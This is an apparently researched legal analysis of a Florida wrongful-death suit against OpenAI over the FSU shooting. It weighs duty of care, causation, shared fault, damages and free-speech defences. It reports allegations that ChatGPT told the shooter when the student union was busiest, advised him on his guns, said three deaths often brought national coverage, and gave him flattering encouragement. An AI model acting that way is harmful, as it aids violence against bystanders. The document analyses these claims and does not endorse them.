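The leading Florida case is *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997). Thomas Knapp bought a rifle and ammunition at a K-Mart after drinking a case of beer and a bottle of whiskey. His handwriting was so bad that the clerk had to help him complete the federal form. Knapp then shot his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, leaving her paralysed. The Florida Supreme Court held that a shop can be liable if it sells a gun to a customer it knows is drunk and he then shoots someone.

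*Kitchen* helps Joshi because it shows that a supplier's duty can cover a third party whom the customer deliberately injures, and that the duty can apply to a sale as well as a loan. In one respect, OpenAI had more control than K-Mart, which had only one chance to refuse Knapp. OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to Ikner again with every answer and could in principle have stopped after any message.

The comparison is much weaker on what the defendant knew. The clerk dealt in person with a visibly drunk man, but nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI saw Ikner's messages before the shooting. The court in *Kitchen* relied on section 390 of the Restatement, which covers a supplier who "knows or has reason to know" that the customer is likely to be dangerous. Joshi's lawyers allege that OpenAI "knew or should have known".

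The Restatement distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know." A person has "reason to know" something if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. "Should know" can also require him to investigate. OpenAI had Ikner's messages on its computers, so Joshi can argue that it already had the information. OpenAI can reply that storing data from hundreds of millions of accounts does not by itself give a company "reason to know" everything in them.

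ChatGPT also differs from the gun that Knapp used to shoot Kitchen. A gun is dangerous in anyone's hands, but ChatGPT is mostly harmless, and Ikner got his weapons elsewhere. The Restatement's rule concerns physical goods, so OpenAI can repeat its argument that ChatGPT is not a product. Joshi might do better by comparing ChatGPT to a shooting instructor than to a gun. An instructor who kept teaching a student after the student asked about attacking his own university could hardly claim that the lessons were harmless, but a judge would probably treat that case as ordinary negligence rather than entrustment.

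The lawyers also refer to OpenAI's decisions to "provide, restore, or continue" access for dangerous users. There is no public evidence that OpenAI suspended Ikner's account, so "restore" does not seem to apply to him. The lawyers say he broke the company's usage policies, but they do not identify which messages did so or when. A question about opening hours would not obviously break any rule unless OpenAI had connected it with his other questions.

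### Should OpenAI have to warn people as a therapist does?

The best-known American case on the duty to warn strangers is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police briefly detained Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

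California's Supreme Court held that when therapists realise, or should realise, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy but held that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". California has since limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

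In the suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, OpenAI told the federal court in San Francisco that a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", which arises when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, does not apply to it, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI filed the motion to dismiss weeks before its unredacted text became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

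In Florida, OpenAI's position is stronger still, because the state's courts have refused to follow *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a psychiatrist's outpatient had shot and killed a man, and the victim's parents argued that the psychiatrist should have warned their son. An appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that a psychiatrist has little control over a voluntary outpatient, cannot reliably predict violence, and would damage patients' trust by disclosing what they say. Another Florida appeals court declined to impose a duty to warn in *Green v. Ross* (1997).

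Florida's legislature has since changed part of this. For years the law allowed psychiatrists to disclose a patient's threat but did not require it. Since 2019 they must tell the police if a patient makes a specific threat to kill or seriously injure "an identified or a readily available person" and they judge that the patient apparently intends to carry it out imminently and is able to. They may also warn the potential victim but are not required to. Similar rules apply to psychologists and other mental-health professionals. The law protects professionals from being sued for making these reports, but it does not expressly let a victim sue one who stays silent.

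If a judge applied the same standard to OpenAI, Joshi would probably still lose on this point. Ikner made no specific threat in the published messages, and nobody had made a clinical judgment about him. His question about "3 plus at fsu" was alarming, but it was about news coverage. It would be odd to require a chatbot company to report a customer on weaker evidence than Florida requires before a psychiatrist must report a patient.

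A chatbot company resembles a therapist in some ways. Ikner confided in ChatGPT about his loneliness and his thoughts of suicide, and OpenAI had a written record of what he said. But OpenAI had not agreed to treat him, and a therapist, unlike OpenAI, sees few patients and is trained to assess them. Still, some of the reasons for protecting therapists from liability apply less strongly to OpenAI. It does not have a therapist's professional duty of confidentiality, and it had more control over ChatGPT's side of the conversation than a psychiatrist has over an outpatient's life.

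*Boynton* also concerned a psychiatrist who allegedly stayed silent. A psychiatrist would have a much harder time relying on that decision if a patient had asked about a shooting at his university and the psychiatrist had then explained how to use a shotgun. Joshi therefore has little to gain from calling ChatGPT a therapist. She would do better to accept that therapists often have no duty to warn and argue that OpenAI's duty comes from the help ChatGPT gave.

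### Have courts ruled on an AI company's duty to strangers?

As of early December 2026, no reported ruling had settled whether an AI company owes a duty of care to someone killed by its user. Judge Anne Conway's 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let negligence claims go ahead under Florida law, but the person who died in that case was the app's own user, and a company can owe its users a duty that it doesn't owe to other people.

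In a case closer to Joshi's facts, a man killed his mother and then himself, and both estates blame ChatGPT. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the son's estate to continue its federal suit, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. His reason was that he doubted the mother's estate's separate suit in state court would resolve the federal claims, so the ruling has little bearing on duty. The mother's case is more relevant to Joshi because it concerns someone killed by a user.

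A woman in California has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). She can argue more easily than Joshi that OpenAI should have protected her in particular, because the man was allegedly using ChatGPT to write about her. Nothing in Ikner's published messages pointed to Chabba, so Joshi must show that OpenAI owed a duty to people on the campus generally.

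The Tumbler Ridge suits could produce an important ruling on duty before Joshi's case does, but the ruling might not help a Florida judge much. OpenAI has argued that those suits raise significant questions of British Columbia law, according to Weichel, and the court could also apply California law, where *Tarasoff* is still a leading precedent. The judge in Tallahassee has to predict what the Florida Supreme Court would do, which has never adopted *Tarasoff* but has applied *McCain* broadly for more than thirty years.

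## Did ChatGPT's answers cause Chabba's death, and who would pay?

Even if OpenAI owed Tiru Chabba a duty of care and breached it, Joshi must still show that the breach caused his death. ChatGPT's advice about the shotgun, though among the most alarming messages, probably made no difference because the shotgun didn't fire. Its answer about the student union is more clearly linked to his death. Its emotional influence on Phoenix Ikner could have mattered more than either, but will be very hard to prove.

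If Joshi proves causation, an exception in Florida's rules on shared fault could make OpenAI liable for the whole award, even if a jury thought Ikner much more at fault.

### Cause in fact and proximate cause

Under Florida's standard jury instructions, Joshi must usually show that negligence by OpenAI contributed substantially to the death and that the death would not have happened without it. The second requirement is called cause in fact. Joshi's lawyers repeatedly call ChatGPT a "substantial factor" in the death, which addresses only the first requirement. The negligence does not have to be the only cause.

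Joshi must also show that this is more likely than not. In *Gooding v. University Hospital* (1984), a man died of a burst artery after emergency-room staff allegedly failed to diagnose it in time. The Florida Supreme Court ruled against his estate because its expert had not testified that prompt treatment would probably have saved him.

That rule makes claims about influence hard to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten in a million troubled young men would carry out an attack without a chatbot, and fifteen in a million with one. The chatbot would have raised the risk by half, but there would be only a one-in-three chance that any particular attacker who used it attacked because of it. Joshi would lose on those figures. She needs evidence that ChatGPT at least doubled the risk or, more realistically, evidence about Ikner himself.

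The law also limits liability to proximate causes, meaning those with a close and foreseeable enough link to the harm. For example, whoever taught Ikner to drive helped him reach the campus, but a court would not hold that person liable for the shooting.

### When does a crime break the chain?

When a deliberate crime follows someone else's carelessness, the carelessness often doesn't count as a legal cause of the harm, because the criminal made his own choice. Florida law makes an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. In *Vining v. Avis* (1977), Avis allegedly left a rental car at Miami airport with the key in the ignition, in an area with many car thefts. A thief took the car and injured someone while driving it. The Florida Supreme Court let the injured person's suit against Avis go ahead.

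Justice Harding applied the same principle to a shooting in *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997). An unknown gunman had shot Lawrence McDonald in the parking lot of a Wal-Mart in Jacksonville, and a jury found the store and the shopping centre's owner negligent in their security. Harding quoted section 449 of the Restatement, under which a crime does not excuse a defendant if its likelihood is "one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent". He also cited an appeals court's ruling that a rape and murder did not excuse a landlord who had failed to provide reasonable security.

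Joshi can apply this reasoning to ChatGPT fairly easily. A chatbot needs safeguards partly because some people will try to use it to hurt others. If OpenAI carelessly left those safeguards out, it can't claim that the resulting violence was unexpected.

OpenAI can answer that Wal-Mart's customer was shot on the store's premises, whereas ChatGPT was far removed from the shooting at the student union. It can also cite courts elsewhere that have treated a mass murderer's determination as outweighing other people's mistakes. In *Nowlan v. Cinemark* (2016), a federal judge in Colorado ruled for the owner of a cinema where a gunman had killed twelve people, because the gunman's planning and intent were the predominant cause. The appeals court in *James v. Meow Media*, the Kentucky video-game case, also thought the parents would probably have failed on proximate cause.

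Neither case applied Florida law, and in Florida a jury usually decides proximate cause. A judge can decide it instead only if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. The ruling on duty will also influence the ruling on proximate cause. A judge who held that OpenAI had to guard against violent users would struggle to find that violence by a user was too unexpected for OpenAI to be liable, although OpenAI could still argue that this particular shooting came about in a freakish way.

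### Were the same facts a search away?

OpenAI's main public defence is about cause in fact. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the information in ChatGPT's answers "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", Martin reported. Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* reports that he also called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool.

This defence is stronger than it may sound. If ChatGPT had refused to answer Ikner that morning, he could have typed the same questions into a search engine. Gun makers publish their manuals online, and Google Maps shows when many public places are busy. He was also a student at FSU, so he could have seen the lunchtime crowd for himself. If he would have had the same facts a minute later without ChatGPT, its answers did not cause the death, however careless OpenAI was.

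Joshi's lawyers reply in the complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be more complex than a simple internet search. They say it "accepted Ikner's framing, elaborated on it" and asked follow-up questions to keep him talking. Joshi's lawyer Bakari Sellers called ChatGPT a "co-conspirator" at a news conference, according to Orlando Weekly.

"Co-conspirator" is too strong, since a conspiracy requires an agreement and nothing published shows one. But the underlying point is reasonable. Someone who searches for how many victims it takes to make the news has to read through articles about real shootings, and may come across grieving families or a helpline on the way. ChatGPT gave Ikner a number directly. It had also been helping him with his homework, clothes and love life for a year, so he may have trusted it more than he would trust a list of links. The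 difference between ChatGPT and search had narrowed by April 2025, though, because Google was already putting AI-written summaries above many of its results.

Joshi might also compare OpenAI with K-Mart, which could not have escaped liability for selling a rifle to a drunk man just by saying that another shop would have sold him one. The comparison is limited because the other shop would also have done wrong, whereas a website that lists a building's busy hours does nothing wrong, so it is fair to assume that Ikner could have used one.

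Joshi has to show that ChatGPT differs from a search engine and that the difference changed what Ikner did. OpenAI's defence that the facts were public applies only to claims about the information ChatGPT gave him. If OpenAI's fault was failing to pass the conversation to a human reviewer, causation would depend on whether a reviewer and the police could have stopped Ikner in time.

### The advice about guns

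Joshi's lawyers say that Ikner relied on ChatGPT's advice when he tried to use the shotgun. But they also say that the shotgun failed to fire and that he killed Chabba with the Glock. They don't explain why the shotgun failed.

On these facts, the shotgun advice is unlikely to have caused Chabba's death. Without it, Ikner would presumably have had the same useless shotgun or gone straight to the Glock. The failed attempt may even have delayed him slightly. Joshi could argue that the instructions gave him the confidence to get out of the car, but he also had the Glock, so it seems unlikely that he would have gone home just because he lacked advice about the shotgun.

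The lawyers offer less about the Glock, which is more important. They allege that ChatGPT told Ikner the gun had no safety, that it was designed to be "quick to use under stress", and that he should keep his finger off the trigger until he was ready to shoot. The last part is standard safety advice. Knowing that there was no safety catch to release might have saved him a moment's confusion, but the gun would have fired when he pulled the trigger whether he knew this or not.

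Ikner may also have known how to handle guns already. Leon County's sheriff, Walter McNeil, said on the day of the shooting that Ikner had taken part in several of his office's training programmes, but did not say whether these included shooting. If they did, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT taught him very little. Joshi could answer that a trained shooter would not have needed to ask about a safety catch three minutes before an attack.

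Prosecutors also say ChatGPT advised Ikner on how well a gun would work at close range, according to Fortune (2026). Joshi's lawyers say that conversation was about a shotgun, which again is the gun that didn't work. They also say ChatGPT discussed where a head wound is most likely to kill. That could have mattered if Ikner aimed at Chabba accordingly, but the lawyers say only that he "struck him with bullets". Medical evidence could settle this point.

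### The answer about the student union

Chabba lived in another state and was on campus for work. If Ikner had attacked an hour or two earlier or later, Chabba might well have been somewhere else. ChatGPT's answer about when the student union was busiest could therefore be a cause in fact of his death, in a way that general advice about guns is not.

A coincidence of timing would not normally satisfy proximate cause. If bad directions make a driver late and a tree then falls on his car, the person who gave the directions is not liable for the damage. But telling a gunman when a building is full is dangerous precisely because more people will be there to shoot, and Chabba was one of those people.

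It is hard to show that the answer affected Ikner's timing. He allegedly spent most of the hour before the attack in a parking garage, then drove to the union about half an hour into the busy period that ChatGPT had given. He may have been following ChatGPT's advice by waiting for the building to fill up, but he may also have been hesitating or trying to figure out how the shotgun worked.

The order of the messages could matter a lot. If Ikner asked about the union after his 11:54 question about the safety catch, as News 6 and WTXL suggest, he was already on campus with two guns, and ChatGPT's answer could have done little more than confirm a decision he had made. If he asked earlier in the morning, the answer could have determined when he set out. The original logs should contain the times.

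OpenAI will say that any student knows a food hall is busy at lunchtime, which is probably its best use of the public-information defence. But Ikner still asked ChatGPT, which suggests he was unsure or wanted reassurance, and a jury could infer that he used the answer.

### The answers about news coverage

These answers couldn't have helped Ikner fire a gun or find a victim, so they could have caused the death only by affecting his motive. Joshi's lawyers allege that he wanted national attention. ChatGPT told him that a recent school shooting had received little coverage because nobody died, and then that three deaths was often the unofficial bar. Someone seeking fame could take that to mean he had to kill people, not just frighten them.

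If he took it that way, the answers are among the most harmful in the logs. But it is common knowledge in the United States that shootings at universities make the news, and Ikner had asked about Columbine and Virginia Tech the month before. He is unlikely to have been willing to shoot people but unwilling to kill them until he read about a threshold.

Ikner's behaviour offers only limited support for the idea that he was following ChatGPT's answer. As quoted in the complaint, the answer also mentioned manifestos, live footage and graphic video as things that increase coverage, but the lawyers do not allege that Ikner left a manifesto or filmed anything. He kept shooting after he had hit several people, which would fit a target of three deaths and an intention to kill as many people as he could equally well.

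### Emotional encouragement

Joshi's strongest theory of causation may be that a year of conversation with ChatGPT turned a lonely student into a killer. If it did, the attack would not have happened without ChatGPT, so the public-information defence and the question of which gun he used would be irrelevant.

Her lawyers say cautiously that the relationship "appears to have emboldened him" and that ChatGPT provided "what he viewed as encouragement". They mention a "very flattering and supportive" reply a few days before the shooting, after Ikner said he was struggling with his mental health. Supporting someone in that state is not obviously wrong, and ChatGPT had also advised him to see a therapist.

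It is unclear whether ChatGPT pushed Ikner towards the attack or held him back. A friendly chatbot might have kept him away from real friends and made his grievances seem reasonable. It might also have been the only thing that comforted him, and delayed the attack. Both could be true at different times. His own account would help, but he is unlikely to give one before his criminal trial, and because he faces the death penalty, he would have an obvious reason to blame ChatGPT. Psychologists could testify for each side, but they would have to infer its effect on him from thousands of messages, and they may never interview him.

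A judge could let this theory survive the motion to dismiss. Proving it under the *Gooding* standard would be much harder.

### What about the guns themselves?

Ikner was 20 at the time of the shooting, and Florida generally bars people under 21 from buying guns. Without his stepmother's guns, he would have had to borrow or steal one, or buy one illegally. His access to her guns was therefore a more obvious cause of Chabba's death than anything ChatGPT told him. Joshi's lawyers say he "obtained" the guns from her but don't say how, and they don't allege that she knew what he was going to do.

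This does not excuse OpenAI, because a death can have several causes, but it could reduce what OpenAI pays. Florida's statute on shared fault lets a defendant ask the jury to assign part of the blame to someone the plaintiff has not sued. The defendant has to name that person in its pleadings and prove the person's fault at trial. OpenAI could try this with the stepmother, though it would need evidence that she stored the guns carelessly. Blaming her, a sheriff's deputy, in front of a Tallahassee jury would also be risky.

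### What could the family recover?

Under Florida's Wrongful Death Act, each survivor can recover the value of the support and services they lost. According to the text in the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), a jury calculating that value can consider Chabba's probable net income, the cost of replacing what he did for the family, how long he and each survivor would both have been alive, and the years left until the children grow up.

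Joshi and the children can also recover for lost companionship and mental pain. The Act treats any child under 25 as a "minor", as the Florida Supreme Court explained in *BellSouth v. Meeks* (2003), which Syfert quotes. Chabba's children were ten and four, so both qualify. Florida sets no general cap on these awards, which could be very large for a family with young children.

The estate's claim is narrower than the complaint suggests. The estate can recover earnings lost between the injury and the death, but these amount to almost nothing because Chabba died the same day. Its main claim is for his net accumulations, which could be substantial for a 45-year-old regional vice president. The family can't recover for any pain Chabba felt before he died, because Florida's Wrongful Death Act replaced that claim with the survivors' claims for their own suffering.

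A jury can award punitive damages only if Joshi proves intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for compensation. Gross negligence requires conscious disregard for people's lives or safety. Missing a dangerous user among hundreds of millions would probably not qualify, but releasing a model after clear internal warnings that it encouraged violent people might.

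Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is more. The limit rises to four times the compensation or $2 million if the defendant acted solely out of unreasonable financial gain and its decision-makers knew how dangerous the conduct was. Joshi's lawyers seem to be aiming for this higher limit when they accuse OpenAI of preferring "better financial outcomes" to safety, but it would be hard to prove that financial gain was the only motive. Florida removes the cap only if the defendant specifically intended to cause harm, according to FindLaw's *Florida Tort Reform-1999*, and nobody suggests that OpenAI did.

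### Would OpenAI pay its share, or everything?

Suppose a jury values the family's losses at $10 million and finds OpenAI 20 per cent at fault and Ikner 80 per cent. Under the general rule in section 768.81 of Florida's statutes, each defendant pays only for its own percentage of the fault, so OpenAI would owe $2 million and Ikner $8 million. Joshi would probably never collect most of Ikner's share, because Ikner was a student when police arrested him and insurers don't usually cover deliberate crimes.

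But section 768.81 does not apply to "any action based upon an intentional tort", meaning a deliberate wrong such as battery. In such an action, the older rule of joint and several liability applies, and a plaintiff can collect the whole award from any liable defendant. OpenAI would owe $10 million. It could seek reimbursement from Ikner, but would probably recover little.

| OpenAI's share of the fault | What it owes if fault is divided | What it may owe under the exception |
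|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $10 million |

In *Merrill Crossings*, the Florida Supreme Court applied the exception to a defendant that had not committed the deliberate wrong itself. Wal-Mart had only been careless, but the court held that McDonald's suit was in substance about the shooting, so the jury did not have to assign any fault to the gunman. Harding thought it would be "irrational" to let a business reduce its liability because of a crime that was "exactly what the security measures are supposed to protect against".

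The Supreme Court of Florida applied this rule to a car-rental company the same day, in *Stellas v. Alamo Rent-A-Car, Inc.* (1997), and held that the assailant's name should not have been on the verdict form. If the judge in Tallahassee followed these decisions, the jury might never write down the 20 per cent in the example.

Defence lawyers have long complained about this result. In an earlier case over a drunken customer's attack at a Burger King, the restaurant's lawyers pointed out that it would have owed only 20 per cent if the customer had been careless instead of violent, according to Florida Trend. The restaurant's own mistake would have been the same. The objection is fair, and the best answer is that someone has to bear the loss when the criminal can't pay, and a careless business has a weaker claim to protection than an innocent victim.

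Florida's legislature has changed the law several times since *Merrill Crossings*, mostly in favour of dividing fault. In 2006 it abolished what remained of joint liability for economic losses in ordinary negligence cases. In 2011 it declared that in product cases "fault should be apportioned among all responsible persons". OpenAI could cite that declaration against Joshi's strict-liability claims. But the legislature was responding to a car crash case, and it kept the exception for intentional wrongs, which still appears in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026). The current definition of a negligence action includes product claims, as did the version the court considered in *Merrill Crossings*.

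Two more recent changes, both from 2023, don't seem to help OpenAI either. One bars people from recovering anything if they were more than half to blame for their own injuries, and nobody blames Chabba. The other, in the Florida Senate's *Premises liability for criminal acts of third parties* (2024), requires juries to consider a criminal's fault despite the exception. It applies only when someone hurt while lawfully on a property sues those who own, lease out, operate or manage it. Wal-Mart could use that rule today, but OpenAI doesn't seem able to, because it did not run the student union and ChatGPT is not a property that Chabba was visiting.

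Joshi can argue that the legislature knew about *Merrill Crossings*, reversed it for property owners, and chose to leave it in place for everyone else. OpenAI can reply that this is absurd, because the owner of the building where a shooting took place would pay only its share while a software company in another state paid for everything. It could add that lower courts have not applied *Merrill Crossings* to every case involving violence. A Florida District Court of Appeal (2009) called it "easily distinguishable" in a suit against a bar. However, the trial court in that case had assigned fault to the injured man and to another person, not to the alleged attacker, so the decision would not help OpenAI much against a blameless victim like Chabba.

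Joshi has the better argument on the current text, though no Florida appeals court appears to have applied the exception to a chatbot. The judge can rule on the motion to dismiss without deciding this question, but it could affect settlement talks well before a court decides it. If the exception applies, OpenAI would gain little from persuading a jury that Ikner was mostly to blame, and would have to persuade the jury that OpenAI was not liable at all.

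## Do free speech or Section 230 protect OpenAI?

Two defences could defeat some of Joshi's claims even if OpenAI's carelessness led to her husband's death. One is the First Amendment, which limits how far American courts can penalise speech. The other is Section 230, a federal law from 1996 that generally protects online services from liability for information that other people provide. The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to Joshi's claims about the facts ChatGPT gave Phoenix Ikner, but a much smaller one to her claim that a person should have reviewed his conversations. Section 230 probably doesn't cover ChatGPT's answers at all, because nobody outside OpenAI wrote them.

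Only the free-speech defence has clearly come up in the case so far. Law360's summary of OpenAI's motion to dismiss mentions neither the First Amendment nor Section 230, but in October 2026 Joshi told the court that OpenAI "can't hide behind the First Amendment to shield its conduct", in Law360's words. The word "conduct" is useful to her because the Constitution protects speech much more than conduct, so she would like the judge to treat the suit as one about how OpenAI built and ran a piece of software.

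OpenAI's argument may well resemble the one Character Technologies made in *Garcia*, the Florida suit over a teenager's suicide. The company compared its chatbots to an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, which earlier plaintiffs had blamed for suicides. "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims," its lawyer Jonathan Blavin wrote, according to Courthouse News.

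### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

OpenAI can raise the First Amendment as a defence even though Joshi is a private person, provided that somebody's speech rights are at stake. The amendment restrains the government, but the Supreme Court has treated awards of damages in private lawsuits as government action since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case.

OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the speaker of ChatGPT's answers. Companies have speech rights, and OpenAI chose how to train ChatGPT and what sort of answers it should give. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games, even though a game's software produces much of what appears on the screen in response to the player. People write a game's script, however, but nobody at OpenAI chose the words that Ikner read about the student union.

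Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar problem in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful and remove them. She didn't answer the question, and she was writing only for herself.

ChatGPT's output might also be the user's speech. Someone who has ChatGPT draft a protest letter and then sends it is surely speaking. This argument doesn't help OpenAI much, because Ikner was asking for information that morning rather than trying to express himself.

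Another view is that a chatbot's output is nobody's speech. TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, took this view in a brief opposing Character Technologies. It argued that a language model generates text statistically, without human intent or expressive purpose, and that copyright law already denies protection to works no human made. The copyright comparison is weaker than it looks, because copyright exists mainly to reward authors, while the First Amendment also protects audiences.

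Perhaps the most useful version of the free speech argument for OpenAI is that users have a right to receive information, whoever produced it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail and did not need to decide whether foreign governments had any rights.

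There is good reason to give chatbot output some protection, because without any, a government could order chatbots to give only its own views on gender or marriage, as a critic of the lawsuits pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. But the law could bar the government from censoring political answers and still let a widow sue over a chatbot's advice to a gunman.

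The law professor Goldman noticed that relying on listeners' rights lets a company avoid saying that it published the output, an admission that could hurt it in a libel case. But he thought this approach also gave up some of the company's strongest arguments, and he was uncomfortable celebrating the right to receive messages when the recipient had allegedly used them to harm himself. That right is even harder to celebrate in Joshi's case, where the recipient allegedly killed other people. OpenAI would have to emphasise the rights of its millions of other users, who would lose access to information if ChatGPT became too cautious.

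### What did *Garcia* decide about speech?

Judge Anne Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the company hadn't adequately explained its comparison of chatbots to video games and other protected media, and she wrote that it had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind both Character.AI and ChatGPT.

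Conway let the suit go ahead without deciding that chatbot output is unprotected, and she left the company free to raise its free-speech defense again with more evidence. Cheddar's headline is slightly misleading, because the dispute was about the rights of the company and its users. Conway did write in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but Goldman pointed out that nobody seemed to have argued otherwise.

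Garcia also argued that even if the output was speech, the First Amendment would not protect output that led a teenager to kill himself, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). Judge Conway did not need to accept that argument to let the case continue.

The ruling drew a lot of criticism. Goldman called the suggestion that there was no speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", since stringing words together is speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the decision mistaken. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but Conway did not allow the appeal.

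The critics are probably right that ChatGPT's output is speech, since a sentence about when a building is busy informs its reader no matter how it was produced. But that doesn't settle whether a court can award damages for it, because the First Amendment doesn't protect some kinds of speech, such as fraud and threats.

Other courts have not settled the question. A federal court in Illinois was more protective of speech in *Angelilli v. Activision*, where it rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users. In a passage Goldman quotes, the court wrote that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel suit by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge applied ordinary libel rules and relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that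 it could be wrong, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Those warnings would not help OpenAI much against Joshi, whose complaint is not about factual errors.

Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, suggested that the suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting could let courts decide whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. As of early December, there were no public reports that an appeals court had decided the question.

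### When is a speaker liable for someone else's crime?

If the judge in Tallahassee treats ChatGPT's answers as speech, the outcome will depend on older cases in which people blamed a broadcast, a book or an advertisement for an injury, and most of those plaintiffs lost.

The free speech question starts with *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader. He had suggested in a speech at a rally that the Klan might take revenge on the government. The Court held that a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

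Judging by the published messages, ChatGPT's answers to Ikner don't meet the legal test for incitement. The attack began minutes after his last question, so the timing might meet it. But ChatGPT did not urge him to do anything, and there is no evidence that OpenAI wanted anyone to attack the university. If Joshi can win only by proving incitement, she will probably lose.

*Zamora v. CBS* (1979) is geographically the closest of the older cases. Ronny Zamora was fifteen when he shot and killed his 83-year-old neighbour in Miami Beach. He and his parents sued the three national television networks, saying that years of violent programmes had made him insensitive to violence. A federal judge in Florida dismissed the suit because the networks owed no duty under Florida law and imposing one would violate the First Amendment, partly because broadcasters could not tell which programmes might make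 them liable.

OpenAI can use *Zamora* against the claim that a year of conversation emotionally encouraged Ikner. The comparison is less convincing for the morning of the shooting, because the networks sent the same programmes to everybody and knew nothing about Zamora, whereas ChatGPT was responding to Ikner's own questions. Zamora was also suing over his own crime, while Joshi is suing over the death of her husband, who had done nothing wrong.

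*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the mushroom-guide case, supports OpenAI's defense of the factual information ChatGPT gave. The appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and it mentioned the "gentle tug" of the First Amendment as a reason not to create one. OpenAI could argue that if a publisher is not liable when false information in its book leads readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, a chatbot company should not be liable for accurate information about a shotgun.

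But Putnam had neither written nor edited the guide. OpenAI's own system composed the answers, which makes OpenAI look more like an author. The court was also considering whether a publisher should investigate a book, while Joshi's complaint is about what OpenAI should have done with messages it already had.

### Could Joshi rely on the murder-manual case?

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows that the First Amendment does not protect every set of instructions. James Perry killed a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland after the woman's former husband hired him. Perry had followed instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders, and a federal appeals court let the case go ahead. Paladin settled before trial.

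The court reasoned that a detailed guide to murder was not the abstract advocacy that *Brandenburg* protects. This helps Joshi because it means practical help can be enough, even without proof that ChatGPT urged Ikner on.

The main problem for Joshi is intent. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it meant the book to help criminals, and the judges thought a jury could have inferred that intent from the book anyway. They warned that in other cases the First Amendment might forbid liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge that the information one imparts could be misused". Nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted to help murderers, and ChatGPT's published answers on guns and busy hours have obvious lawful uses. *Rice* also concerned aiding and abetting, which is not one of Joshi's eight counts.

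A less famous case, *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), may suit Joshi better. The magazine had printed an advertisement headed "Gun for Hire", in which a mercenary said he would consider all jobs. A man used it to arrange the murder of his business partner, Richard Braun, and Braun's sons sued the magazine. The federal appeals court that covers Florida upheld a verdict in their favour. The magazine had been careless but had not intended the murder. The court held that the First Amendment still allows liability when an advertisement carries a "clearly identifiable unreasonable risk" on its face.

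*Braun* binds the judge in Tallahassee where it applies, unlike *Rice*, *Winter* and *Zamora*. But it is a limited precedent for Joshi because it concerned an advertisement, which gets less constitutional protection than most speech, and because the court stressed that the magazine could see the danger without investigating.

### Does it matter that Ikner never stated his purpose?

Most of the questions asked of ChatGPT have innocent explanations. *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that someone afraid of school shootings could easily wonder what would happen after one at FSU. It adds that most people who contemplate suicide never become mass shooters, and that it is natural to want information about attempts to assassinate a president.

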